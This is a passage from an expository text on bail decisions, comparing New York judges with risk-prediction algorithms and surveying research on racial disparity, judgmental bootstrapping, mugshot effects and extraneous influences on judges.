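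Black people were 48.8% of defendants in New York and 57.3% of those the judges jailed, so the judges were not, on the whole, keeping Black defendants out of jail. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the second figure with the results of several versions of re-ranking, each of which jailed as many people as the judges did.

| Policy | Change in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share | Combined |
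|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Ranking by risk alone | −24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% |
| Same racial shares as the judges | −24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Equal release rates for all groups | −23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% |
| Lower of the judges' share and the share of defendants | −22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 80.4% |

Ranking by risk alone raised the Black share by 2.5 percentage points, even though the algorithm didn't use race. The researchers call the differences very small given the sampling variability in their test data. The increase is small, but it is unlikely to be chance because it is much larger than the standard error of 0.3 points on each figure.

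For the other versions, the researchers ranked Black, Hispanic and white defendants separately by risk and counted the riskiest in each group as jailed until they reached the group's limit. For every 1,000 defendants, equal release rates would put about 29 fewer Black people in jail than ranking by risk alone, and would lead to only about 2 more missed court dates. The increase is small because the people freed by the change were just slightly riskier than the people jailed in their place.

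Compared with the judges, the same policy would jail about 22 fewer Black defendants per 1,000 and prevent about 26 missed court dates. Because it would reduce disparity as well as failures, a concern for racial equity, at least when measured by who is in jail, can't justify the judges' rankings.

The policy requires different risk thresholds for different groups. A white defendant with a 30% risk of missing court might go to jail while a Black defendant with the same risk goes home. Some people will see this as a fair way to correct an existing disparity, and others as discrimination. In the United States, the policy would also invite a legal challenge because decisions would depend explicitly on race.

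### How much of the gap reflects risk?

Equal release rates are an obvious goal if the groups are equally likely to miss court. If they are not, release rates could differ somewhat even when judges treat equally risky people alike. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull also used New York City data and tried to separate differences due to risk from differences due to unequal treatment.

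Arnold, Dobbie and Hull measured disparate impact, which here means a difference in release rates between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved, but they showed that they needed only the average risk of each group, not the behavior of each person.

Here is an invented example with 100 defendants in each of two groups.

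| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail if released | 20 | 40 |
| Would not fail | 80 | 60 |
| Released, and failed | 12 | 20 |
| Released, and did not fail | 68 | 45 |
| Release rate | 80% | 65% |
| Release rate among those who would fail | 60% | 50% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 85% | 75% |

Court records supply the third and fourth rows. Once the researchers know the first row, the rest is arithmetic. Among people who would fail, Group A's release rate is 10 points higher, and among people who would not, it is also 10 points higher. So 10 points of the 15-point gap are disparate impact. The other 5 arise because Group B contains more people who would fail, and judges release fewer of those in either group. (When the two differences aren't equal, the method averages them, giving each the weight of its share of all defendants.)

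The researchers estimated the first row using the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose 31% of released Group B defendants fail under judges who release 65% of the group, 33% under judges who release 75%, and 36% under judges who release 85%. A line fitted to these points reaches about 40% at a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would have no missing outcomes, so 40% is the estimate of the group's average risk.

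In New York, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants to disparate impact, and the rest to differences in risk. Most judges released white defendants at higher rates than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The size of this difference varied a good deal between judges and tended to be larger among stricter ones, so how much race affected a defendant's chance of release depended on which judge was working that day.

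The method's weak point is its extrapolation. No judge releases everyone, so the estimate depends on the failure rate continuing to rise along the same line beyond the most lenient judges. If the few people even those judges jail are much riskier than the line implies, and one group has more of them, the split between risk and disparate impact will be wrong.

Disparate impact also doesn't show what the judge was thinking. A judge may hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, or hold everyone to the same standard but use race as a clue to risk, which economists call statistical discrimination. Or the judge may rely on something like a defendant's neighbourhood, which differs by race even among people who would behave the same way. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

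This result rules out the explanation that judges gave up accuracy for racial equity by treating Black defendants more leniently, because judges treated Black defendants more harshly for the same behaviour.

### Algorithms can have the same fault

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull then applied their method to a machine learning model they had trained on New York data without using race as an input. The model's recommended release rate was 8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

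Leaving out race doesn't prevent this, because the model's other inputs can differ by race among people who would behave identically. For example, two men may have done similar things in the past, and both would return to court if released. One has three old arrests because he grew up where police often stopped young men. The other grew up where police made fewer stops and has none. If arrests help predict misconduct on average, the model will rate the first man as riskier, and it will make this error more often for whichever group the police stopped more.

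The three economists proposed a correction in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024). They use differences between judges to estimate how far the inputs differ by race among people who would have the same outcome if released, then remove that difference before the model makes its predictions. In New York, the corrected algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination and predicted misconduct more accurately, because the method also adjusts for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

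In the invented example, the correction would have judges release members of Group B at the same rates as members of Group A who would behave the same way. They would release 60% of the 40 who would fail and 85% of the 60 who would not, or 75 people. Group A's release rate would still be 80%, so 5 points of the gap would remain, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues simulated equal release rates. Someone who thinks the remaining gap is the product of an unjust society may want to close it too, and statistics can't settle whether they should.

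Both approaches require designers to use information about race, at least while building the algorithm. A rule forbidding any use of race would therefore prevent them from correcting a disparity that the other inputs create.

### When the records are biased

All of these comparisons use police and court records without correcting for possible bias. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, that bias lengthens Black defendants' criminal records, which the algorithm uses as inputs, and raises their re-arrest rate, which the algorithm may be trained to predict.

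The bias in criminal records may affect predictions of missed court dates less than expected. In the linear formula that Kleinberg and colleagues used to approximate their model, an extra felony arrest lowered the predicted chance of missing court by less than half a percentage point, after accounting for past missed court dates and other features. But the formula only roughly approximated the model, so arrests could still have affected the model's predictions in ways the formula didn't capture.

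Biased outcomes are harder to deal with. Suppose that people in two groups commit the same offences after release, but police catch 20% of offenders in one group and 30% in the other. The second group's re-arrest rate will be 50% higher, and an algorithm that predicts re-arrest perfectly will rate its members as riskier. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's proposed correction wouldn't remove this bias, because it equalises the treatment of people with the same recorded outcome. If the records exaggerate Black defendants' misconduct, their estimate for New York's judges is probably wrong too, with risk accounting for less than the third of the gap they attribute to it and disparate impact for more than two-thirds.

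Missed court dates are less exposed to this problem than re-arrests, because they don't depend on where police patrol. They are still somewhat exposed, since a defendant who can't get time off work or find childcare is more likely to miss a hearing, and a judge may excuse one absence and issue a warrant for another. Even so, a court worried about biased policing has a good reason to predict missed dates instead of arrests.

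## Why a model of the judge outperforms the judge

Judges are probably misjudging risk, because worries about violence, full jails and racial equity don't explain why they so often jail safer defendants and release riskier ones. They may give the wrong weight to facts in the record, such as an old missed court date. They may also react to things outside the record, such as a defendant's manner, that don't help predict who will return to court. To find out how much those reactions worsen their decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of the judges.

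This model, which the researchers call the predicted judge, uses the same recorded features as the risk model but predicts whether the judge will jail the defendant instead of whether the defendant will miss court. For a defendant with recorded features *x*, it gives a probability of jail, *Ĵ*(*x*). The researchers trained it without any data on who missed court. It also avoids the problem of selective labels, because the records show whether the judge jailed or released each defendant.

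The researchers simulate the predicted judge's decisions by jailing people in order of *Ĵ*(*x*), starting with those whom judges are most likely to jail. The model's one advantage over real judges is that it treats the same record the same way every time. It learned everything from their decisions, including any mistaken ideas they share about particular charges, and it has only the file, while they also see the defendant.

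### A judge whose assessments shift

Suppose a judge jails anyone whose risk of missing court seems to be above 30%. According to the record, one defendant has a 20% risk and another has 40%. Something in the courtroom is equally likely to lower each of the judge's assessments by 15 points, leave it unchanged or raise it by 15 points.

| Shift | Defendant with a 20% risk on record | Defendant with a 40% risk on record |
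|---|---|---|
| −15 points | 5%, released | 25%, released |
| None | 20%, released | 40%, jailed |
| +15 points | 35%, jailed | 55%, jailed |

The judge jails the defendant with a 20% risk a third of the time and the defendant with a 40% risk two-thirds of the time, an average of one detention per pair. A model trained on many of the judge's decisions would give the second defendant twice the first's probability of detention. If it also detained one defendant per pair, it would always jail the 40% defendant and release the 20% defendant.

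If the shifts are noise, the defendants' true risks stay at 20% and 40% whatever the judge thinks. The judge's releases then produce

2/3 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.267

expected failures per pair, while the predicted judge's produce 0.20. The model wins because it never releases the riskier defendant on a whim.

If the shifts are true differences in risk, the people the judge releases have risks of 5%, 20% and 25%, each a third of the time. That gives (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25)/3, or 0.167 expected failures. The predicted judge still produces 0.20, because people with the first record have an average risk of 20%. The judge now does better than the predicted judge, because the judge noticed which defendants were safer or riskier than the average for their record.

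Most real judges probably fall somewhere in between. If half of each shift reflects a real difference in risk, so that a defendant who seems 15 points safer is actually 7.5 points safer, the judge produces 0.217 expected failures, slightly worse than the model. The two tie when two-thirds of each shift is real.

A judge who understood that only half of each shift was real could halve it before deciding. The 20% defendant would then never seem riskier than 27.5%, and the 40% defendant never safer than 32.5%, so the judge would make the same decisions as the model. Someone who gives extra information its proper weight can't do worse on average than someone who ignores it. If preventing missed court dates is what real judges care about, and they do worse at it than the predicted judge, they must be giving too much weight to what they see in court or misreading it.

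The judge's estimate of risk, *h*, may depend on private information *z* and noise *w* as well as on *x*. The average estimate for people with the same record is E[*h* | *x*]. *h* should predict missed court dates better than this average if *z* matters more than *w*, and worse if *w* matters more. Because judges don't record *h*, the researchers compare the judges' decisions with *Ĵ*(*x*) instead.

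### Judgmental bootstrapping

Psychologists had been building models like this for decades under the name "judgmental bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called bootstrapping. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces part of the idea to Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who suggested in 1923 using a formula to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. In 1961, Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson suggested that a computer applying a person's own rules might sometimes decide better than the person.

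The best-known early test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Goldberg was interested in experts who rarely learn how their cases turn out, such as a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges which callers are in danger. Without outcome data, nobody can train a model to predict outcomes. But the psychologist judges better on some days than others, and Goldberg thought that removing this inconsistency might improve the predictions even without that data.

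Goldberg checked this using ratings of 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated all the patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted the linear formula that best predicted their ratings from the 11 scores. He then compared both sets of ratings, the clinician's and the formula's, with the diagnoses.

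The formula was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of the 29 cases, but the gain was small. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had one of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate than its clinician 79% of the time.

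Goldberg used an equation that separates what a clinician loses through inconsistency from what the formula misses:

clinician's accuracy = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and *G* measures how closely the clinician's formula agrees with the best one. Their product, *G*·*R*ₑ, is the accuracy of the clinician's formula when it is applied consistently. *R*ₛ measures how well the clinician's formula predicts the clinician's ratings, and is below 1 when the clinician is inconsistent or uses patterns that a linear formula can't express. *C* is positive if the clinician's departures from the formula help predict the diagnosis.

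For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, so the formula's accuracy was 0.31. *R*ₛ was 0.77, so departing from the formula lowered the clinician's accuracy by 0.072. *C* was 0.08, and the insight it measures raised accuracy by 0.046. The clinicians had some useful insight that the formula lacked, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

Goldberg's clinicians and the formulas that modeled them used the same 11 scores. The model of New York's judges was at a disadvantage because the judges had information that it lacked.

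### How often it works, and why

Models of judges usually outperform the judges, but not always. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies from medicine, business, education, psychology and other fields, and found that the models were more accurate overall. They found no clear evidence that the judge's expertise mattered. The judges did better in some studies, including those of clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests and polygraph examiners judging whether people were telling the truth. Models and judges tied in a study of psychologists and case managers predicting which prisoners would become violent.

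Whether a model outperforms the judge can also depend on how it treats the data. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, while models of them were right 72% of the time. But some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg adjusted for this, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on.

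More recently, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 Americans to estimate monthly high temperatures in cities around the world. Replacing people's estimates with the predictions of a model trained on those estimates improved accuracy, most of all for cities in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. The participants were not experts, but the experiment was large and the researchers published their analysis plan in advance.

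The usual explanation is that the model extracts the expert's sound underlying policy from erratic decisions. Dawes once held this view, but he came to doubt that the policy needs to be very sound. He and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested formulas whose weights were random except for their direction, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. These formulas roughly matched or outperformed the models of the experts in four of five comparisons.

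In one of the five cases, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon had rated applicants to its graduate programme. Its ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students. The correlation was 0.25 for a model of the committee, 0.39 on average for models with random weights, and 0.48 for a model with equal weights. The committee had therefore contributed little beyond knowing which facts to consider and whether each counted for or against an applicant.

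If the predicted judge does better than the actual judges in the New York study, that is evidence that judges do worse when they depart from the usual treatment of a record. The usual treatment could still be unwise.

The predicted judge's advantage over the real judges also isn't a reason for courts to use it. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) recommends modeling the judge where data on outcomes are missing or poor, and modeling the outcomes themselves elsewhere. New York had good data on missed court dates, so a court that wanted a prediction would use the risk model. The predicted judge is useful there only for working out what the judges were doing wrong.

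### The result in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the predicted judge with real judges by contraction, as they had with the risk model, but now chose the extra people to jail in order of *Ĵ*(*x*). The table compares these choices with those of the second most lenient fifth of judges. The figures for random selection are calculated from the release rates.

| How to choose whom else to jail | Drop in failures with 6.6 points more detention | Extra detention for a 9.9% drop in failures |
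|---|---|---|
| At random | about 8% | about 8 points |
| The second fifth of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Predicted judge | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Risk model | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The predicted judge could prevent as many failures as the real judges with 28.8% fewer extra detentions, or 35.5% more failures with the same number of detentions. Its only information about who misses court came from the judges' own decisions, so the judges would have done better by following their own habits more closely.

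According to the researchers, the predicted judge gets roughly halfway from the judges to the risk model. For the second fifth of judges, that is right for detentions, since the risk model saves 3.8 points of extra detention and the predicted judge saves 1.9. For failures, the share is closer to a third, since the risk model adds 10.2 points to the judges' reduction in failures and the predicted judge adds 3.5.

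The predicted judge and the risk model use the same recorded features, so the rest of the gap must come from how the judges weigh the record, not from anything they saw in court. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges in New York gave too little weight to important facts such as the defendant's criminal record.

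The researchers also used the predicted judge to re-rank all defendants, and again it did better than the judges but worse than the risk model. They found the same advantage over judges in the national data from 40 counties. Re-ranking provides weaker support than contraction because it relies on estimated outcomes for jailed defendants. Those estimates would favour the predicted judge if judges had useful private information.

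### One judge or a crowd?

The predicted judge might instead have outperformed the judges because of the "wisdom of crowds". When many people estimate something, their errors partly cancel out, so the average is often better than a typical individual's estimate. A model trained on the decisions of many judges could benefit from this effect.

If one judge were always too hard on shoplifters and another were always too hard on drunk drivers, a model trained on both judges' decisions would treat each group more moderately and might outperform both judges. Its advantage would then come from correcting disagreement between judges, called pattern noise, and would not show that either judge was inconsistent from one day to the next.

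Goldberg's data show that the objection is serious. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical clinician's formula. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. For these clinicians, pooling opinions improved accuracy more than making each person consistent did.

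To remove the effect of pooling many judges' decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a separate model on the cases of each of the seven judges who had heard at least 5,000. They then used each model to choose which other defendants to jail among those the most lenient judges had released. All seven models did better than the stricter judges' actual decisions.

So a model of one judge can outperform the stricter judges without combining many judges' decisions. The test is less direct than Goldberg's, though, because he compared each clinician with a model of that same clinician, while the New York study compared a model of one busy judge with the stricter judges as a group. If the seven busiest judges were also unusually good at assessing risk, models of them might outperform the group without outperforming the seven judges themselves. All seven would have to be better than average, which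 is possible if judges improve with practice, but nothing in the study suggests it.

### Decisions on high-risk defendants

The predicted judge also shows that judges have the most trouble with high-risk defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues divided defendants into fifths by predicted risk and measured how much the predicted chance of jail varied within each fifth. In the lowest-risk fifths, almost everyone had a low chance of jail. Among the highest-risk defendants, the chance varied widely. Some were very likely to go to jail, while others with similar risk were about as likely to go free as low-risk defendants.

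New York's judges could recognise the safest defendants but could not reliably recognise the riskiest. The researchers had some reason to expect judges to recognise both, because Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren had found that school principals can pick out their best and worst teachers but struggle to tell apart those in the middle. The judges' difficulty with the riskiest defendants matters because most of the gain from re-ranking comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released.

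Judges' moods don't explain all of this variation. The predicted chance of jail depends only on recorded features, so if two equally risky defendants have chances of 20% and 80%, something in their files must account for the difference. Judges are consistently underestimating the first defendant's risk or overestimating the second's. There is also less room for variation among low-risk defendants, because a chance of jail that averages 10% can't fall far.

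But inconsistency does add to the problem for many high-risk defendants. Two defendants with the same record will get different decisions about one time in ten if that record carries a 5% chance of jail, and half the time if it carries a 50% chance.

### What counts as noise

Judges may learn something useful in court even though the predicted judge outperforms them. In the example of the two defendants, the model outperformed the judge even when half of each shift reflected a real difference in risk. The New York result shows only that, on balance, judges lost more by departing from the usual treatment of a record than they gained from their private information. Some judges may still have had information worth acting on, which an average across many judges would not reveal.

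Judges may also have departed from the record out of sympathy, for example to spare a defendant's children. Such departures count as noise in the test if they lead to more missed court dates, even if they were not mistakes by the judge's own standards.

Some of the apparent noise may come from differences in who could pay bail. If a judge sets bail at $1,000 for two men with identical records and only one can raise it, the data will contain one release and one detention. The predicted judge averages out these differences in ability to pay along with the judge's inconsistency, and it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from the differences in ability to pay.

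The test also cannot identify what the judges were reacting to. One judge might always jail defendants who slouch, while another is harsher after a bad night's sleep. If neither slouching nor the judge's sleep helps predict who will miss court, and the files mention neither, the two judges look equally noisy in the data.

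## Which features sway judges when they should not

Researchers have since identified some of the things that judges react to, starting with the current charge, which is in every case file.

### A minor charge and a long record

Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges handle the riskiest defendants worst, and that the current charge helps explain why. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), a post about the New York study, the law professor Cass Sunstein writes that judges treat high-risk people as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk people as high-risk when it is serious. He calls this current offense bias.

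By the linear formula that roughly approximates the New York model, a 22-year-old arrested for shoplifting who has missed five court dates is about 19 points more likely to miss court than a 45-year-old with no record arrested for carrying a gun. The missed dates account for 10 of those points, age for 7 and the gun charge for 2, leaving aside any effect of the shoplifting charge. A judge who goes by the charge will release the younger defendant and jail the older one.

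The current charge may also explain why the predicted judge gave equally risky defendants such different chances of jail. Sunstein attributes the release of high-risk defendants "in large part" to the current charge, but the post gives no figure.

*Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Sunstein, 2019) describes the bias as related to availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A robbery charge is more vivid than a four-year-old warrant listed on a rap sheet. This explanation is plausible, but court records show only what judges decided, and other motives could produce the same pattern. A judge might expect more blame if an accused robber disappears than if an accused shoplifter does, or might feel that a serious charge deserves some jail time whatever the law says about bail.

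The risks of flight and violence are more respectable reasons for relying on the charge, but neither justifies it well. The algorithm's predictions already account for the stronger incentive to flee a long sentence, because it learned from how released defendants with serious charges behaved. Judges might jail people with serious charges to prevent violence, but the re-ranking results suggest that they did this poorly.

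### What a mugshot predicts

The New York data did not show how defendants looked. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used arrest records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, along with the mugshots the sheriff's office posts online. They collected arrests from January 2017 to January 2020 and kept 51,751 cases. Judges detained about 23% of the defendants. The researchers counted people as released if they left on recognizance or posted bail within three days. Police take the mugshot shortly before the hearing, so it shows roughly what the judge will see.

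The researchers trained two models to predict the judge's decision. One used boosted trees, as in New York, with the charge, criminal record, age and sex as inputs. The other was a neural network that used only the pixels of the defendant's photograph. Combined, the models ranked defendants by their chance of jail with an AUC of 0.780, while the photograph alone scored 0.625. Guessing scores 0.5, so the photograph alone achieved 0.125 of the combined models' 0.280 improvement over guessing, or 44.6%. Measured by R², the share of variation a model explains, the photograph accounted for 0.03 out of 0.11, or 27%.

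Ludwig and Mullainathan say that the face explains between 27% and 44.6% of the predictable variation in detention. But the two models together explained only 11% of all the variation in judges' decisions, and the photograph alone explained about 3%. Some of what the network found was also in the file, since a photograph shows a person's sex and rough age. The photograph must therefore add less to the file than the range of 27% to 44.6% suggests.

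Even so, detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants whose photographs the network scored highest and the quarter it scored lowest. The gap between men and women was 10.2 points, and the gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8. That last figure is slightly at odds with the idea that judges fixate on the charge, but "violent" is a crude category (in New York it mostly meant simple assault), and judges in Charlotte may weigh charges differently from those in New York.

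To check whether the network's predictions merely reflected familiar prejudices, the researchers paid people to rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also showed people pairs of defendants of the same sex, race and approximate age, and paid them 5 cents each time they correctly guessed which one the judge had jailed. The guesses were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

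Without any controls, defendants whose photo score was 10 points higher were 7.0 points more likely to go to jail. Controlling for sex, age, race, all the ratings and the guesses reduced the figure only to 6.2 points, so race and attractiveness explain little of what the network found. These controls did not include the charge or the criminal record. If people arrested for certain offences tend to look different in their mugshots, some of the apparent effect of the face is due to the charge or criminal record.

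### Finding words for the difference

To find out which facial features affect the network's predictions, Ludwig and Mullainathan created pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except in their predicted chance of jail. A network like this can have millions of parameters, and reading them would not reveal those features. Comparing real mugshots doesn't help much either, because any two faces differ in many irrelevant ways.

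Changing the pixels of a photograph to raise its score soon produces something that doesn't look like a face. The researchers avoided this by training two more networks against each other. One generated artificial mugshots and the other learned to distinguish them from real ones, until the artificial ones looked realistic. The researchers could then change an artificial face in small steps to raise or lower its score while keeping it realistic. In one series, the chance of jail rose from 13% to 41%.

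The researchers first tried the method on age, where they knew what people should see. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people each looked at 50 pairs of faces that differed in the predicted chance of jail. At first they did little better than chance, but with feedback after each pair, they were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them described the difference as grooming, using words such as "scruffy", "shaved" and "cleaner".

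To look for a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, so that neither could help it predict. They made new pairs of faces and showed them to 52 people. About 22% of their comments described a wider, rounder or fuller face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

The researchers worried that they might read their own ideas into the pictures, as people do with inkblots, so they had participants choose these descriptions without help. A different group then rated the real mugshots for both features on nine-point scales, so that the researchers could compare the ratings with the judges' decisions.

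| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rate, top quarter compared with bottom quarter | 5.5 points lower | 7 points lower |
| Change in detention for each point on the scale | −2.0 points | −2.3 points |
| The same, after controlling for the other feature, demographics, rated traits and guesses | −1.0 point | −2.2 points |

The evidence is clearly stronger for heavy faces than for grooming. When the researchers add controls, the result for heavy faces hardly changes, but the result for grooming falls by half, to about twice its standard error of 0.5 points. The grooming effect could still be real. If tidy defendants look more competent and judges release people who look competent, then controlling for apparent competence removes part of the effect of grooming.

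To see whether practitioners already knew about these features, the researchers asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what makes judges detain people. Nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race. The staff then guessed which defendants judges had jailed in 360 cases, and their guesses predicted the decisions about as well as the photo score did. Together, the guesses and the photo score explained about twice as much as either did alone, which suggests that the staff and the network were using different information. When asked afterwards which aspects of appearance mattered, a few staff members mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

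*The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) calls the influence of defendants' faces on judges "Mugshot Bias" and argues that without algorithms nobody would know about it or current offense bias. That seems right for heavy faces, but it is less obviously true of the current charge, since anyone with the court files could have checked how it influenced judges.

### Is the face a sign of risk?

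A judge who reacts to a defendant's face might be using it as a rough guide to risk, if people with certain faces are more likely to offend. Ludwig and Mullainathan think one could argue that this is never ethical, but they also tested whether it would be accurate.

The photo score did predict re-arrest. Among released defendants, those with a score 10 points higher were re-arrested 6.1 points more often. The question is whether that is enough to explain how judges reacted. Judges jailed people about 6.1 points more often for every 10 points of predicted re-arrest risk, so a difference of 6.1 points in risk should raise detention by

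0.61 × 6.1 ≈ 3.7 points

A photo score 10 points higher raised the judges' detention rate by 7.0 points. By this calculation, risk could account for a little over half of that increase, leaving 3.3 points unexplained.

This calculation covers only released defendants, and the face might be a better guide to risk among the jailed. But to fully explain the judges' reaction, the link between face and re-arrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants as among released ones. The quarter of defendants with the highest photo scores would then have a re-arrest rate 59 percentage points above that of the lowest quarter. By comparison, the rates for people arrested for felonies and for misdemeanours differ by 7.8 points. The police may also react to faces when they decide whom to arrest, which would make the face look like a better guide to behaviour than it is.

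Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges are making an error. That is reasonable for the photo score as a whole, but it doesn't follow for each of the two features, because the test did not check whether scruffy or thin-faced defendants are re-arrested more often. The test also measured only re-arrest, not missed court dates, and someone who looks dishevelled because they have nowhere to live may well find it harder to get to court. However, the researchers report that neither feature seems to be just a stand-in for poverty, drug use or mental illness.

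The researchers also had ordinary people play the judge. Each participant saw a defendant's charge and prior arrests with a mugshot altered at random to look more or less groomed or heavy-faced. Participants jailed defendants with worse records more often, as they should have, but they also jailed those with scruffier or thinner faces more often. Because the alterations were random, the faces must have caused the difference. No one has yet tested whether real judges behave the same way, and the researchers present the two features as hypotheses for others to check.

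### Meal breaks

The other influences researchers have studied don't come from the defendant. None of the studies below were about bail, so they apply to New York's judges only to the extent that judges react to these influences in any court.

The best-known study concerns parole in Israel. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso studied more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking* (2011). Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time right after a snack or lunch break. The rate then fell steeply until the next break, after which it rose sharply again. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* cautions that sessions varied in length, so the figures for the end of a session rest on fewer cases, and that on most days the rate did not quite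 reach zero.

Comparing parole decisions just before and just after lunch works only if the cases are similar. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that they weren't, because the order of cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before it took a break, and within each session prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of cases and succeeded only 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Even if every prisoner with a lawyer went first, the success rate would fall only from 35% to 15%, so this ordering can't account for the whole drop.

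Andreas Glöckner showed in simulations that judges unaffected by hunger could produce much the same pattern just by managing their time. Suppose a grant takes 8 minutes to hear and a refusal takes 5. With 6 minutes left before lunch, a sensible judge will hear a case that looks like a quick refusal and leave one that looks like a grant until afterwards. The last decision before lunch will then nearly always be a refusal, and the first one after lunch will more often be a grant.

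Hunger or fatigue may still have affected the decisions, but the fall from 65% doesn't measure how much, and the study can't support the popular claim that a prisoner's release depends on whether the judge has eaten.

### Football and hot days

Sports results are a cleaner test because nobody schedules cases based on who will win. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan studied juvenile courts in Louisiana and found that judges gave longer sentences after the state's leading college football team unexpectedly lost. Chen reports a similar pattern in a much larger set of asylum and federal district court cases.

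In 22,282 asylum decisions, judges were 3.7 percentage points more likely to grant a claim from an applicant without a lawyer the day after a win in the National Football League than the day after a loss. For applicants with a lawyer, the effect was about half a point. Chen takes this to mean that lawyers protect applicants from the judge's mood. But the estimated difference between the two groups, 3.2 points, has a standard error of 1.7, so it could be partly chance. Having a lawyer was also associated with an 18.6-point higher chance of asylum, about five times the football effect for applicants without one.

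Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that immigration judges granted fewer claims on hotter days. In a 2022 reanalysis, Holger Spamann corrected coding errors in their data and added more years of cases, and the effect disappeared. The original study covered a very large number of decisions, but a large sample alone does not protect against such errors.

A more general reason for caution is that researchers can test any number of irrelevant influences, and the surprising results are the most likely to be published. If someone tests 20 influences that have no effect, on average one will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. Chen's article alone covers elections, wars, the sound of lawyers' voices, and matching first initials. It reports that defendants who shared a first initial with the judge received sentences 8% longer.

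The effect of defendants' birthdays is one of the more convincing items on Chen's list. Chen and Arnaud Philippe found that American federal judges tend to round down the days in a sentence, but not the months, on the defendant's birthday. The effect is absent on the days just before and after. In France, where some defendants are absent from court, it appears only when the defendant is present. Chance would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but an effect limited to the days beyond whole months changes very little for the defendant.

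### The case before

A judge's decision in one case should not affect the next, but it seems to. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue examined 106,071 asylum decisions and found that judges were between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points less likely to grant a claim if they had just granted one. The estimates control for the applicant's characteristics and for how often the judge and the city's other judges had recently granted asylum. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points.

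The order of the cases is also unlikely to explain the result. If similar applicants tended to come one after another, grants would follow grants, but the researchers found the opposite.

They attribute the pattern to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. People who invent a sequence of coin tosses usually switch between heads and tails too often, and a judge who has granted three claims in a row may feel that a refusal is due. But the judge might instead be comparing each applicant with the last one, so that an ordinary claim looks weak after a very strong one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and Srinivasan (2023) points out in *Judicial Scarring* that it predicts the same pattern in these data as the gambler's fallacy.

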